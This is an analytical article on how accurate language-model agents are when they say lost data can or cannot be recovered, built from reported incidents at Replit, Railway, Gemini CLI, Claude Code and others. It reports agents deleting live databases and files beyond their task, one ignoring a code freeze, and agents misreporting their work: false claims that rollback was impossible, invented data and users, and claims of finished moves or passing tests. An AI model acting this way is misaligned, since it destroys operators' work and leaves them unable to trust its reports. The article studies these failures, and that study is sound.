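# Accuracy of language-model agents' claims about whether lost data can be recovered

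## What it means for lost data to be recoverable, and what an agent can see

A language-model agent is a language model that acts on files, databases or online services by calling tools. People use such agents for work like writing software, sorting folders and maintaining websites, and occasionally an agent deletes something nobody asked it to delete. The agent's own message is often the first account of the loss that anyone reads. That message may contain a recovery claim, which is any statement that the data can, cannot or may be recovered, or that a backup exists. An agent may wrongly say that data is gone for good when somebody could restore it, or that it is safe when no copy survives.

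A tool call is a request the model writes in a fixed format, such as a terminal command or an instruction to a web service. The harness, the software around the model, carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. It also gives the model its permissions and background information. The operator is the person who is responsible for the agent's work and has to deal with the loss.

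An agent's knowledge of a deletion is limited to the results of its own calls, the instructions and files in its context, and general knowledge from training. A successful delete command usually returns a short confirmation or nothing at all. The agent can't tell from either whether a copy exists on another machine, in another company's data centre or behind a login it does not have. It would have to make further calls to find out, and for some copies no call it can make would give the answer.

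### What a deletion leaves behind

Computers find stored content through references, such as a name in a folder or an entry in an index. Deleting a file often removes the reference at once but leaves the content on the disk until the system needs the space. Dragging a file to the Trash only moves it to another folder. A delete command in the terminal skips the Trash, where most people look first, but the file's content may still be on the disk.

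A reference can also survive when its content does not. InternetUA's *Я щось зламав* (2026) recounts a case from September 2026 in which a developer had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rebuild a test copy of his working files. The test area contained 614 Windows folders that were pointers to the originals. While cleaning up, the agent followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes. Git, which kept the project's history, could still list thousands of file names afterwards, but their stored contents were gone too, so the listing was not a backup. The account comes from the developer's own Reddit post, and Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, cautions that nobody has independently verified it.

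Once the original content is gone, recovery depends on copies. A backup is a copy that someone makes in advance in case of a loss. A snapshot records the state of a whole disk at one moment. The *Customer Guide* from Frappe, a company that hosts business software, lists the operating system, applications, databases and files among a snapshot's contents. Services such as Dropbox keep earlier versions of each file. Some providers also use soft deletion, which means they keep data that a customer has deleted for a set period, called a retention window, before destroying it. A rollback returns a system to an earlier saved state.

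Copies of data can expire, and their use can be restricted. The hosting company Railway lets customers schedule backups of a volume, the disk attached to a service. According to Railway's *Backups*, daily backups are kept for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days, and customers can restore them only into the same project and environment. A customer who has only the daily schedule and notices a loss after a week will have only backups made after the loss.

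### Four things a recovery claim has to fix

Data is recoverable when a stated party can restore it, by stated means, by a stated time and to a stated extent. If a claim leaves out any of the four, people can disagree about whether the data is recoverable even when they agree on every fact.

Whether the Davidov family's photos could be recovered depended on the method and the time. The venture capitalist Nick Davidov had Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop work, organise his wife's desktop, and he allowed it to delete temporary Office files. The agent deleted a folder that held 15 years of the family's photos. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* dates the incident to 7 February 2026. Because the agent deleted the folder through the terminal, the photos were not in the Trash. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that Time Machine (Apple's backup program) and standard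 disk recovery also failed. Davidov then called Apple, whose staff pointed him to an iCloud feature that restores files that have disappeared from iCloud Drive, and he watched tens of thousands of them load.

Everything Davidov had tried before that call suggested that the photos were gone. Apple's servers still had a copy, however, because Apple keeps such files for 30 days. If he had called in mid-March instead, he could not have recovered the photos that way. Neither NDTV nor the AI Incident Database records anything the agent said about recovery, so the case is evidence about how lost data can look, but not about how agents report it.

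"I cannot restore it" and "it cannot be restored" are different claims. The first is about what one party can do with the means at hand, while the second denies that anyone could restore the data by any means. A single successful restoration refutes the second claim, and establishing it requires ruling out every copy, including copies at companies the agent cannot query. An agent that has checked the Trash, the local backups and the project's history can justifiably say that it cannot restore the data. To say that the data cannot be restored, it has to assume that what it cannot see does not exist. Claiming that data is recoverable requires less evidence, because one route is enough, but somebody must have checked that route.

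In a November 2026 case, this difference depended on the translation of one phrase. William Baude, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes. When he returned from lunch, he found a message in which the agent admitted deleting his current syllabus and his 2023 class notes. Sina's Chinese report, *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), says the agent wrote that the files were not yet restored, then asked whether Baude could restore them through Dropbox or whether it should try. Al Watan's Arabic report, *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026), agrees on both points. However, PC Format's Polish report, *Masz prawo być zły* (2026), says the agent wrote that the files cannot be restored.

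The Polish version is probably a mistranslation, since an agent that believed the files were unrecoverable would hardly have proposed a way to recover them. "Not yet restored" was a true report of what the agent had done so far, but "cannot be restored" would have been false, because Baude got his files back from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* and the other reports. The difference matters because a reader who saw only the Polish version would conclude that the agent had wrongly written off a professor's work.

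Cross places Dropbox's version history outside the agent's reach, but the agent offered to attempt the restoration itself. Nobody has disclosed which interface gave Claude access to the files, so it is unclear whether the agent could have restored them.

### Copies that only the provider knows about

Baude and Davidov could both do the last step themselves once they knew where to look. The customer in the PocketOS case could not, and the company that held the data gave him no answer for more than a day.

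PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026, the AI coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test area meant to be separate from the live service. The agent hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume hosted by Railway. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one deletion request to Railway's API, the interface that lets programs send Railway instructions. The whole process took nine seconds and deleted the volume, which held the live database.

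Everything Railway had published pointed to a permanent loss. It kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, and it warns in its documentation that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." In its guide to the database program Postgres, Railway explains that these backups protect against mistakes in the data but not against deletion of the volume, and that customers should make separate dumps to protect against deletion.

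Answers on Railway's support forum were consistent with this. Eleven days earlier, another customer, antjanlaban, had deleted the wrong volume through the same API request and asked in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) whether even a block-level snapshot might exist. A Railway employee replied that the request "performs an immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period" and that the 48-hour window Railway advertised covered only deletions customers made in the dashboard. After a redeployment overwrote yestheboxer's database, the same employee said in *Redeploying a timescale image caused my volume to be wiped!* that Railway kept no infrastructure-level snapshots of volumes. Railway's support bot told mihaelgirotto01-ai the same thing in *Volume accidentally overwritten* (2026).

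Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still had not told Crane whether recovery was possible. He guessed that either the answer was no and Railway was working out how to tell him, or Railway had no way to recover data at that level and was scrambling to build one. In the meantime, he restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping his customers reconstruct the missing bookings from Stripe payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

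*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced on the Sunday that the data had been recovered, and credited Cooper, who "got our data restored within 30 minutes" of finding out. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete.

Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Besides the backups that customers configure, Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for everyone, in case hardware fails or a data centre is lost. The old API route had deleted the records of PocketOS's backups along with the volume, which made the backups "look unavailable" in the interface. Abdelwahab does not say explicitly which set of backups the engineers used. A person or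 an agent who opened the dashboard on the Friday evening would have seen no backups and could reasonably have concluded that there were none.

A Railway employee's assurance that the company kept no infrastructure-level snapshots is hard to reconcile with its having disaster backups for every customer. The employee may have meant that support staff had nothing they could restore on request, or may not have known about the backups. Either way, people inside the company that held the copies were telling customers something that an outsider would have taken to mean the data could not be recovered.

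Whether the PocketOS database was recoverable on 24 April depended as much on time as on access. Railway could restore it from copies that only Railway could reach, while Crane himself could restore it only to its state three months earlier. For an operator in the middle of an incident, "recoverable" has to mean recoverable before some particular thing goes wrong. On Saturday morning, people were arriving at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. A restoration on Sunday could not have helped them.

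The agent made one remark about recovery. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that deleting a database volume was "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". It was explaining its conduct and nobody had asked it about restoration, so the phrase probably wasn't a considered judgment about whether the data could be recovered. "Irreversible" matched what Railway told its customers but proved wrong for this volume. The agent said it had not read Railway's documentation on how volumes behave across environments, though an agent's confession is weak evidence of what it did or knew.

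Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), dated 1 May, announces that deletions through the API now wait 48 hours before they take effect, as deletions in the dashboard already did. The company also delays deleting the backups. An agent that learned the old rule from its training data, or from the mid-April forum threads, would now tell an operator that such a deletion is final when the operator still has two days to undo it.

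In the same announcement, Railway says that deletion through the old API had "no recovery path", although its engineers had recovered a volume deleted that way a few days earlier. These can both be true if "recovery path" means one that the customer can use. This time the provider has blurred the distinction between "I cannot" and "nobody can".

Railway's new 48-hour recovery window covers deleted volumes but not wiped ones, according to the reply muckenhammer-create received after reporting in *Production Data Loss* (2026) that a volume had been replaced by accident in May. When a volume is deleted, Railway emails the customer a link to restore it. An agent without access to the operator's inbox would not see that email, and the operator may not think to look for it.

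Another customer had read Abdelwahab's post and hoped for the same treatment as PocketOS. Someone had run a command inside the Postgres database that destroyed the section holding its tables, as docrocket-mad explained in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The reply that the forum marks as the solution was no. The two losses looked much alike to the businesses, but the means of recovery were entirely different. PocketOS had lost a volume, which counts as an event in Railway's infrastructure, while here the volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid instruction. The customer had saved a copy of the database's files before any restart, and began decoding the write-ahead log, the running record that Postgres keeps of each change.

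### Partial recovery, and losses that never happened

"To a stated extent" is the part of the definition most easily left out of a short message. A case from July 2026 shows what information is lost when it is omitted. *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026) reconstructs the incident from the developer's Reddit post. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal web project at Supabase, a database host, and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases. One of Prisma's checks needs a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that Prisma empties and rebuilds from the project's recorded changes. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database to use as the shadow database.

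Prisma emptied all 22 tables, deleting nearly 130 entries on software tools along with the user accounts and reviews. It then rebuilt the tables from an outdated record of changes to the database structure. That record did not include the tables for blog posts and access keys, so those two no longer existed. The agent interrupted its routine reports to write that it had to check for damage, then told the developer that the database was destroyed and accepted the blame.

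Backups restored part of the data. The developer found more in other places where it had survived, and had to rebuild and refill the rest of the site. Most of the data was therefore recoverable, so calling it recoverable would have been more accurate than calling it gone, though either claim would have been partly wrong. On Antipov's account, the agent made neither claim. It used the word "destroyed", which accurately described the live database but left open what the backups contained. An alarmed operator could easily take the word to mean that the data was permanently lost.

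Rebuilding lost data from other sources is also different from restoring it. Crane's customers rebuilt their bookings from payment records and emails, which gave them a new record that resembled the lost one but had gaps. Anyone who claims that data "can be recovered" should make clear whether they mean restoring it or rebuilding it.

Occasionally the data was never lost, so someone has to establish that it is missing before asking whether it can be recovered. In May 2026 a Railway customer reported that the company's agent had erased a database volume, created a new one, and then said that any backup would be useful now. Railway holds an agent's destructive changes for review before applying them. The reply to danniel-porto in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (2026) pointed to the customer's screenshots, where these changes had the status "Discarded". If that reading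 of the screenshots is right, the deletion never took effect.

### The two errors

A recovery claim is true or false once it is fixed who would recover the data, by what means, when, and how much of it. An agent makes a false loss claim when it says that nobody can restore data that somebody can restore. The best-known example is the Replit incident of 2025, in which an agent told its operator that a rollback was impossible. An agent makes a false safety claim when it says that data is intact, backed up or restorable and it is not. When recovery is partial, as in the Supabase case, each portion of the data has to be assessed separately.

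A claim is unsupported if it is not based on a relevant check, even if it happens to be correct. Unsupported claims are often confabulations, which are fluent, specific statements that a model produces to fill a gap in its knowledge, without any intent to deceive. The agent can instead abstain, by saying that it does not know whether the data is recoverable and what would settle the question. In the message to Baude, the agent came close to abstaining when it reported that the files were not yet restored and asked about Dropbox.

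Data can also be permanently gone, and then an agent is right to say so bluntly. IFLScience reports that a scientist named Bucher lost his ChatGPT history when he turned off data sharing. OpenAI's AI support agent, and then a human employee after repeated enquiries, told him the data was permanently lost. The company said it deletes the history by design, as a privacy feature. A provider is better placed than anyone else to make that claim, but Railway's forum threads are a reason not to treat support's first reply as final.

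| True state of the data | Agent claims it is recoverable, intact or backed up | Agent claims it is gone | Agent says it does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | True claim, but unsupported if the agent made no relevant check | **False loss claim**: the operator may stop looking while a retention window runs out | Abstention: the operator still has a reason to look |
| Not recoverable | **False safety claim**: the operator may rely on a copy that does not exist | True claim, as in Bucher's case, but unsupported if the agent made no relevant check | Abstention: the operator may spend time on a search that finds nothing |

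## Claims that data is gone when it can be restored

A false loss claim is a statement that data is permanently lost when it can be restored. An agent may make one deliberately to deceive, or by mistake, such as by repeating an out-of-date manual. If everyone believes the agent and nobody tries to restore the data, the incident is recorded as an ordinary loss.

The best-documented case involves Replit, whose website lets people build and run software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor and founder of the software-business community SaaStr, spent nine days using the agent to build an app around a database of business contacts.

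### The deletion and the rollback

Lemkin had reason to distrust the agent before it deleted anything. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, it had used fake data and false reports to hide bugs, and LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reports that it invented 4,000 users. Lemkin had also imposed a code freeze, an order to change nothing. An instruction file in the project told the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission, and his company's account, SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, reports eleven warnings in capital letters. Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, so it depended entirely on the agent following instructions.

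On 18 July Lemkin announced on X that the agent had deleted his live database. PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool* quotes the agent as first telling him that "the database appears empty" and that something seemed to have cleared the data since his last login. It admitted deleting the database without permission only when Lemkin asked whether it had. It said the lost data covered 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies.

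The agent said it had emptied the database by running `npm run db:push` in a panic after its queries came back empty. By that account, the database already looked empty before the command ran. The earlier queries may have failed for some other reason, but nobody has published the logs that would show why.

Lemkin then asked about a rollback. The agent replied that the deletion was irreversible because the command had dropped the existing tables and replaced them with empty ones. By Lemkin's account on X, it also told him that Replit's rollback did not support databases, and that rollback was impossible in this case because the agent had destroyed all database versions. According to heise online, it also said there were no automatic backups.

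Lemkin believed the claim at first. Analytics India Magazine quotes him as writing "No ability to rollback" and reports as fact that nobody could reverse the operation. Then he ran the rollback, and it worked. His post saying that "Replit was wrong" is also dated 18 July, so he probably believed the claim for no more than about a day. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* nevertheless records that the claim delayed recovery, and SaaStr says it nearly prevented recovery.

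Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on 20 July that the deletion was unacceptable and that the company had backups, with "a one-click restore for your entire project state" in case the agent made a mistake. PC Gamer took this to mean that Replit had just added the feature. If so, the agent's claim might have been correct when it was made, but Lemkin's rollback had already worked two days before Masad's post.

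Reports also differ on who recovered the data. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Both accounts could be true if Lemkin started the rollback and Replit's stored copies supplied the data.

### What Replit's documentation covered

The agent's claim contradicted Replit's beginner's guide. The Stack quotes that month's version of the guide, which said that a rollback returned an app to an earlier checkpoint and discarded everything after it, including "any database changes and AI conversation context". The Stack treats the incident largely as Lemkin's failure to read the manual.

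The guide did describe a rollback as affecting the "entire development environment", which could have misled a careful reader, because the agent had stressed to Lemkin that this was live data and not just a development database. Such a reader might reasonably have concluded that the rollback would not restore the live records. At the time, however, Replit used a single database for previewing, testing and live use, so restoring the development data restored the live data too. Lemkin's team had not known this either, and SaaStr admits that it never expected the databases to be the same.

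The feature was only about two months old. Replit (2025) had announced it as "time travel" in its changelog for 16 May, saying that users could move through a project's history and "recover from missteps". *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025), written for Neon, the company that hosted the databases of Replit apps, explains how it worked. Replit's older rollback used Git and restored only code, while each checkpoint in the new system also captured the state of the database. Neon kept a record of all changes to the data, typically for up to seven days, and could create a branch, a version of the database as it stood at a chosen moment, without copying everything. Replit rolled back by replacing the current database with that branch.

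The agent may have described the damage correctly, but its technical reason therefore did not support its conclusion about recovery. Dropping the tables changed the current database but left the recorded history alone, and Soto lists a dropped table among the accidents the feature protects against.

### Lie, invention or old information

Lemkin called the agent's conduct a "lie", though he put the word in quotation marks when he asked on X why Replit had done it. He went further in a LinkedIn video quoted in the AI Incident Database, saying that the agent "finally admitted it lied on purpose". It is unclear from the quotation whether the admission concerned the rollback claim or one of the agent's many other falsehoods. The agent's invented data and evasive first message do support his view that it lied.

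It is hard to see what the agent would have gained by lying about the rollback. It had confessed to the deletion before it ruled out a rollback, and a permanent loss made its conduct look worse. It was not minimising anything else either, and rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100 when asked, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. Proving that it lied would require evidence that it had contrary information, such as a list of available checkpoints or a page of the guide in its context. Getting the agent to admit to lying afterwards would not be enough, because it could have made up the admission too.

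Replit attributed the agent's claim to ignorance. Masad wrote that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", and SFist reports that Replit called the claim a "hallucination", the more common word for confabulation. Replit has an interest in this explanation because a missing document is easier to fix than a dishonest agent, but it also means admitting that the company gave customers an agent with no access to the instructions for its main safety feature. Replit's records could help test the explanation, since they should show what the agent could search and whether it looked for checkpoints before it answered.

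The agent's information may also have been out of date. "Rollback does not support databases" is a fair description of Replit before May 2025, and a model whose training data ended before then could have learned it as a fact. Checking this would require knowing the model's training cut-off and the instructions Replit had given it. The Stack names two models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and according to heise online, Lemkin had probably switched to Sonnet by the time of the deletion.

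Outdated information cannot explain everything the agent claimed. The agent said both that Replit had never kept earlier versions of the database and that those versions had been destroyed, which cannot both be true. This looks more like an answer assembled to support a conclusion than a report of something the agent knew. Missing or outdated information most likely produced the first reason, and confabulation the second. No published evidence establishes that the agent intended to deceive anyone about recovery.

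The evidence that could overturn this judgement is not public. The Stack points out that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and press reports mostly give his paraphrase of the agent's answer about rollback. In a post quoted by NDTV, Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", but Replit does not appear to have published one. The AI Incident Database labels the incident "Unintentional", but software assigned that label, so it adds no evidence.

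### "I cannot restore it" after the redesign

Replit's response changed which claims about recovery are true. Masad announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Heise online reported that the change was in beta testing and would reach all users within weeks. According to Replit's *August 1, 2025* (2025), the agent also gained access to Replit's documentation, and a redesigned database screen made the two kinds easier to tell apart.

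Replit's 2026 documentation describes a more complicated recovery process than the one Lemkin faced. According to *Checkpoints and rollbacks*, a rollback now leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, and that option covers only the development database. The live database needs a separate point-in-time restore, which can go back seven days on the Core plan, according to *Data recovery*. Only people with permission to edit the database may restore it. The agent cannot modify the live database directly, according to *Production databases*, but if it deletes tables or columns in development, publishing the app deletes them from the live database too.

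| Claim about deleted live data | Lemkin's app, July 2025 | Replit's arrangements in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Rollback does not cover it" | False | True, because live data needs a separate restore |
| "I cannot restore it" | Unclear: nobody has disclosed whether the agent could start a rollback | Apparently true, because the agent cannot modify the live database |
| "It cannot be restored" | False | False for as long as the stored history reaches back before the loss |

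An agent on Replit today could therefore truthfully tell an operator that it cannot restore the live data and that a rollback will not help. A useful answer would also mention the point-in-time restore and the deadline for using it.

### Other candidates

The Replit case is the clearest example. The next closest is the PocketOS case, in which the agent used the word "irreversible" in passing. However, Tom's Hardware attributes the early indications that the data was unrecoverable to the hosting company, not the agent.

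In other incidents, someone recovered the files, but the agent is not known to have said that recovery was impossible. Landymore, in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC*, quotes the message Nick Davidov received about his family's photos. Claude admitted that its script had deleted the existing photo folder when it expected an empty one, but the quoted part doesn't mention recovery. In the Hacker News post *Show HN*, the developer rikk3rt describes how Claude Code deleted research notes that had not been backed up for a month. The developer recovered them by writing a tool that extracts files from Claude Code's session history, which preserves text the agent has read or written. The agent would therefore have been wrong to call the notes unrecoverable, but in the message rikk3rt quotes, it only admits to the deletion.

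A third post includes the agent's claim but not the outcome. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, on Google's developer forum, Saw_Moe reproduces an agent's statement that a runaway delete command had removed an entire web app and that its source files "are all gone". The reply apologises and passes the matter to Google's internal teams, but doesn't say whether anyone found a copy. The agent's statement could therefore be a false claim of loss or an accurate report, or it could mean only that the files were no longer in their folder.

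Incident databases are of limited help in finding more such cases, because they catalogue deletions and their entries can repeat an agent's mistaken claim that data is gone. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, still refers to "permanent data loss", and the AI Incident Database still has "Loss of Production Data" in its title for the case. A researcher who searched either database for data that someone later restored could miss the Replit case, which is the best example.

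Two studies from November 2026 cover many more incidents, but neither classifies what agents claimed about recovery. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 episodes from public complaints about three coding agents. Some of the losses appear to have been permanent. In one episode, an agent's attempt to move some folders failed, so it deleted the originals, and the user lost five project directories that had no backup. In another episode, an agent deleted a branch of a project's history, but the user restored it from a copy on a remote server. A report that the work was gone could have been true in the first episode but would have been false in the second. The complaints document no recovery work in 11 of the 30 episodes.

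An agent can also be right to doubt a rollback. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) graded 128 public reports of people using recovery features in agent software and found only 19 full recoveries. Rollback fully succeeded in one report out of 15. A user of the coding agent Aider lost their own unsaved work when they undid a bad edit, and the "revert" function in another tool, Kilo Code, missed changes made by secondary agents. These figures are not success rates, since 98 of the 128 reports rest solely on GitHub issues, which people file mostly when something breaks. But they do mean that it is often sensible to warn that a rollback may not restore everything. Lemkin's agent went much further, telling him that no earlier version existed.

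## Claims that data is safe or backed up when it is not

After a loss, a false claim that data is intact, backed up or restorable can lead people and agents to stop looking for other copies. Before a loss, such a claim can do more harm, because they delete things more readily when they think a copy exists.

The copy that the claim depends on can fail in five ways:

- Nobody made it.
- Somebody made it, but in the wrong place.
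- It was not separate from the original, so deleting one deleted the other.
- It was separate, but the same event destroyed both.
- It still exists, but nobody can restore the data from it.

An agent may act as though a copy exists without saying so, or only the operator may believe that one exists. Neither is a false safety claim by the agent, but the backups fail in the same ways as when the agent makes one.

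### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

Gemini CLI is Google's agent for working on files from a terminal. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta was trying it out alongside Claude Code. Slashdot quotes him calling himself a "curious product manager experimenting with vibe coding", which means building software by telling an agent what to do. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to 21 July. Everything known about it comes from Gupta's report and the session log he attached.

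Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the files into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), the agent correctly answered that it could not rename a folder from inside it, and proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files. The commands that followed can be pieced together from Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, who read the transcript, and from a Hacker News discussion reproduced on the site frontpage:

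1. The agent ran `mkdir` to create the new folder next to the current one. By Gupta's account the command failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked.
2. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The asterisk stands for every file in the current folder, and the two dots stand for the folder above. The command skipped subfolders, so the agent then tried to move those separately.
3. It listed the original folder, found nothing there and declared this stage of the work complete.
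4. Gupta could not find the new folder on his desktop and asked the agent to undo the move. The agent tried to fetch the files back from the new folder, and failed.

The agent made its false safety claim in step 3, when it said the move was complete. This implied that the files were intact at the destination, but by Gupta's account there was no destination. The empty listing of the original folder didn't support the claim, because a move that destroys files also leaves that folder empty. Listing the new folder would have exposed the problem. A failed move is worse than a failed backup because it leaves no original.

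Nobody has established why `mkdir` failed. One commenter suspected that the harness confined the agent to the project folder, and the new folder would have been outside it. That would fit the agent's later statement that security constraints prevented it from searching anywhere else.

### How many of Gupta's files survived

The usual account is that only one file survived. Gupta's explanation, which WinBuzzer and the AI Incident Database repeat, is that the Windows `move` command renames a file when the destination does not exist, so each file in turn took the name "anuraag_xyz project" and overwrote the one before it.

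Gupta warned that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows tool works and had used AI to analyse the failure and write it up. Several commenters in the thread on frontpage thought his explanation was wrong. One pointed out that Windows refuses such a command with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another noted that overwriting should have left one file with the new name, and that no such file appears in the log. A third said that Windows creates the missing folder when it moves several files at once, in which case all the files might have survived somewhere.

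The commenters also contradict one another, and none of them reproduced the whole session. The number of surviving files is therefore unknown. The figure of one is deduced from a doubtful explanation, and nobody has reported finding the file.

In its last message, after several failed searches, the agent wrote "I have lost your data" and called the failure "irreversible". It also said that it had sent the files "to an unknown location" and could not search outside the project folder, so it had no basis for saying that nobody could get them back. Earlier in the same session it had claimed, also without support, that the files were safe. Vanlightly doubted whether he would want an agent in that state to attempt a repair, in case it did more damage.

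The kind of overwriting Gupta described does happen when an agent renames files one at a time. A user of the coding tool Cursor reported a case in *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*. The agent's renaming loop relied on a feature of bash, a program that interprets terminal commands, but the user's Mac was running a different one, zsh. The part of each new name that should have been unique came out empty, so about 883 photos received the same name and each replaced the last, leaving one file of about 50 KB. This account, too, rests on one user's post.

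### Copies that nobody made

In *Antigravity bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the company's coding tool Antigravity describes an agent that falsely claimed to have finished its work. The agent had proposed several changes, including a new 120-line test file, and the user clicked "Accept all". The agent then wrote that it had "successfully implemented and verified" the feature and that both sets of tests were passing. According to the user, the tool had written no files and run no real tests. The user had not yet lost anything, but anyone who believed the summary could have closed the session and discarded the only version of the work. The evidence for this incident is one user's post.

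An agent can also mistake its own context for a backup. A commenter in the Gemini thread on frontpage reported that GitHub Copilot, another coding agent, garbled a file while editing it and then said it would "simply delete the file and recreate it from memory". Its context no longer held enough of the original. The false claim came before the deletion and was the agent's reason for it. The harm was probably small, since the commenter says Copilot can undo one step of file changes.

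ChatGPT made a similar claim to Paul Hebert, a web developer with more than 30 years in the industry, who was using it to organise documents for a legal case. Brinsa retells the story in *ChatGPT Lost the Data and Kept the User*, drawing on Hebert's interview with the newspaper Fort Worth Weekly. The article dates from November 2026, but Hebert says the events began in March 2025.

After three hours of work, Hebert received a chart with three rows and asked where the rest of the data was. ChatGPT replied, "I have it all. I'm going to move it to a new conversation." Hebert knew it could not do that and objected, but the chatbot insisted it had the data. When he asked where, it answered, "I don't know what you're talking about."

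ChatGPT made the false claim in this case and repeated it when challenged. The missing rows had probably never existed, though it is unclear from Hebert's account whether the chatbot had compiled them and then lost them. The case is only a parallel to the agent cases, because Hebert was talking to a chatbot and nobody reports that it was acting on his files. Brinsa points out that a person can check an ordinary wrong answer elsewhere, but can check a promise that work is safe only in the chat where it was made. Asking again took Hebert seconds, while starting over could have taken hours, and by the fourth loss he was blaming himself.

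According to Brinsa, OpenAI states clearly in its help pages that users can still search whole conversations they have archived, but that nobody, including its support staff, can restore ones they have deleted. The chatbot did not give Hebert such a clear answer. He sued OpenAI in May 2026, and his claims remain allegations.

### A backup in the wrong place

In August 2026, a Reddit user, Ecstatic-Big5126, asked Claude Opus 5 to back up their system. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent concluded it had put the backup in the wrong directory and tried to remove it. It ran `rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The folder was the user's Windows profile, which stores their documents, desktop and settings.

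The path to user folders is `C:\Users\` in Windows, but `/c/Users/` in the Unix-style terminal the agent was apparently using. Tom's Hardware suggests that the agent expected the Windows form and mistook `/c/Users/` for a temporary backup.

The agent treated the folder as a stray copy, in effect assuming that the original was safe somewhere else, but it is not quoted as saying so. Its only quoted comment afterwards was "Sorry, typo", with no mention of whether the files survived. If the misplaced backup was inside the profile folder, the command deleted that too.

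The only source for this case is the Reddit post, which is imprecise about the extent of the damage. The user wrote that the agent had wiped "my entire drive", but the quoted command covers only the profile folder.

### Copies that shared the original's fate

The developer in the 48,000-file case appeared to have two protections, a test copy of the project and a Git history, but neither was independent of the originals. The test copy contained Windows junctions that pointed to the originals. Deleting only the junctions would have left the originals intact, but the agent deleted what they pointed to.

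The French report *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* says the agent wrote the cleanup script itself, which did not recognise the links correctly. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the same cause. The script also damaged the local Git history. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, likewise says the agent deleted data that could have helped reverse the changes.

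The test copy failed because it was not separate from the original. The Git history was a separate record, but the same script destroyed it. Git normally keeps its history in a hidden folder inside the project, so a command that deletes the project can also delete the history. One commenter in the Gemini thread remarked that an agent can wipe that folder as easily as any other. The script could not have deleted a copy of the history on another machine.

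No published account quotes the agent as saying that the test copy was independent, but the agent acted as though it was. Its later admission, quoted in the headline of Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026), was true. A person could make the same error. *When an AI agent gets filesystem access* (claudenews, 2026), a commentary not based on first-hand knowledge of the case, argues that many developers would not think of junctions until one had caused them a problem. The evidence is now harder to check because the developer has deleted the Reddit post on which every account depends, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

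In the DataTalks.Club case, it was the operator who trusted the backup copies. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course site, was moving another site, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon Web Services in February 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* (2026) reports that Claude advised him against running both sites on the same infrastructure. He did so anyway to avoid the cost and trouble of maintaining two setups.

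Grigorev had Claude Code use Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform tracks existing infrastructure in a state file. Grigorev forgot to supply this file, so Terraform built duplicates of infrastructure he already had. He stopped the agent halfway, asked it to identify the duplicates, and then uploaded the missing file. He expected the agent to go on removing duplicates, but it ran `terraform destroy`, which removes everything listed in the state file, and the list included DataTalks.Club.

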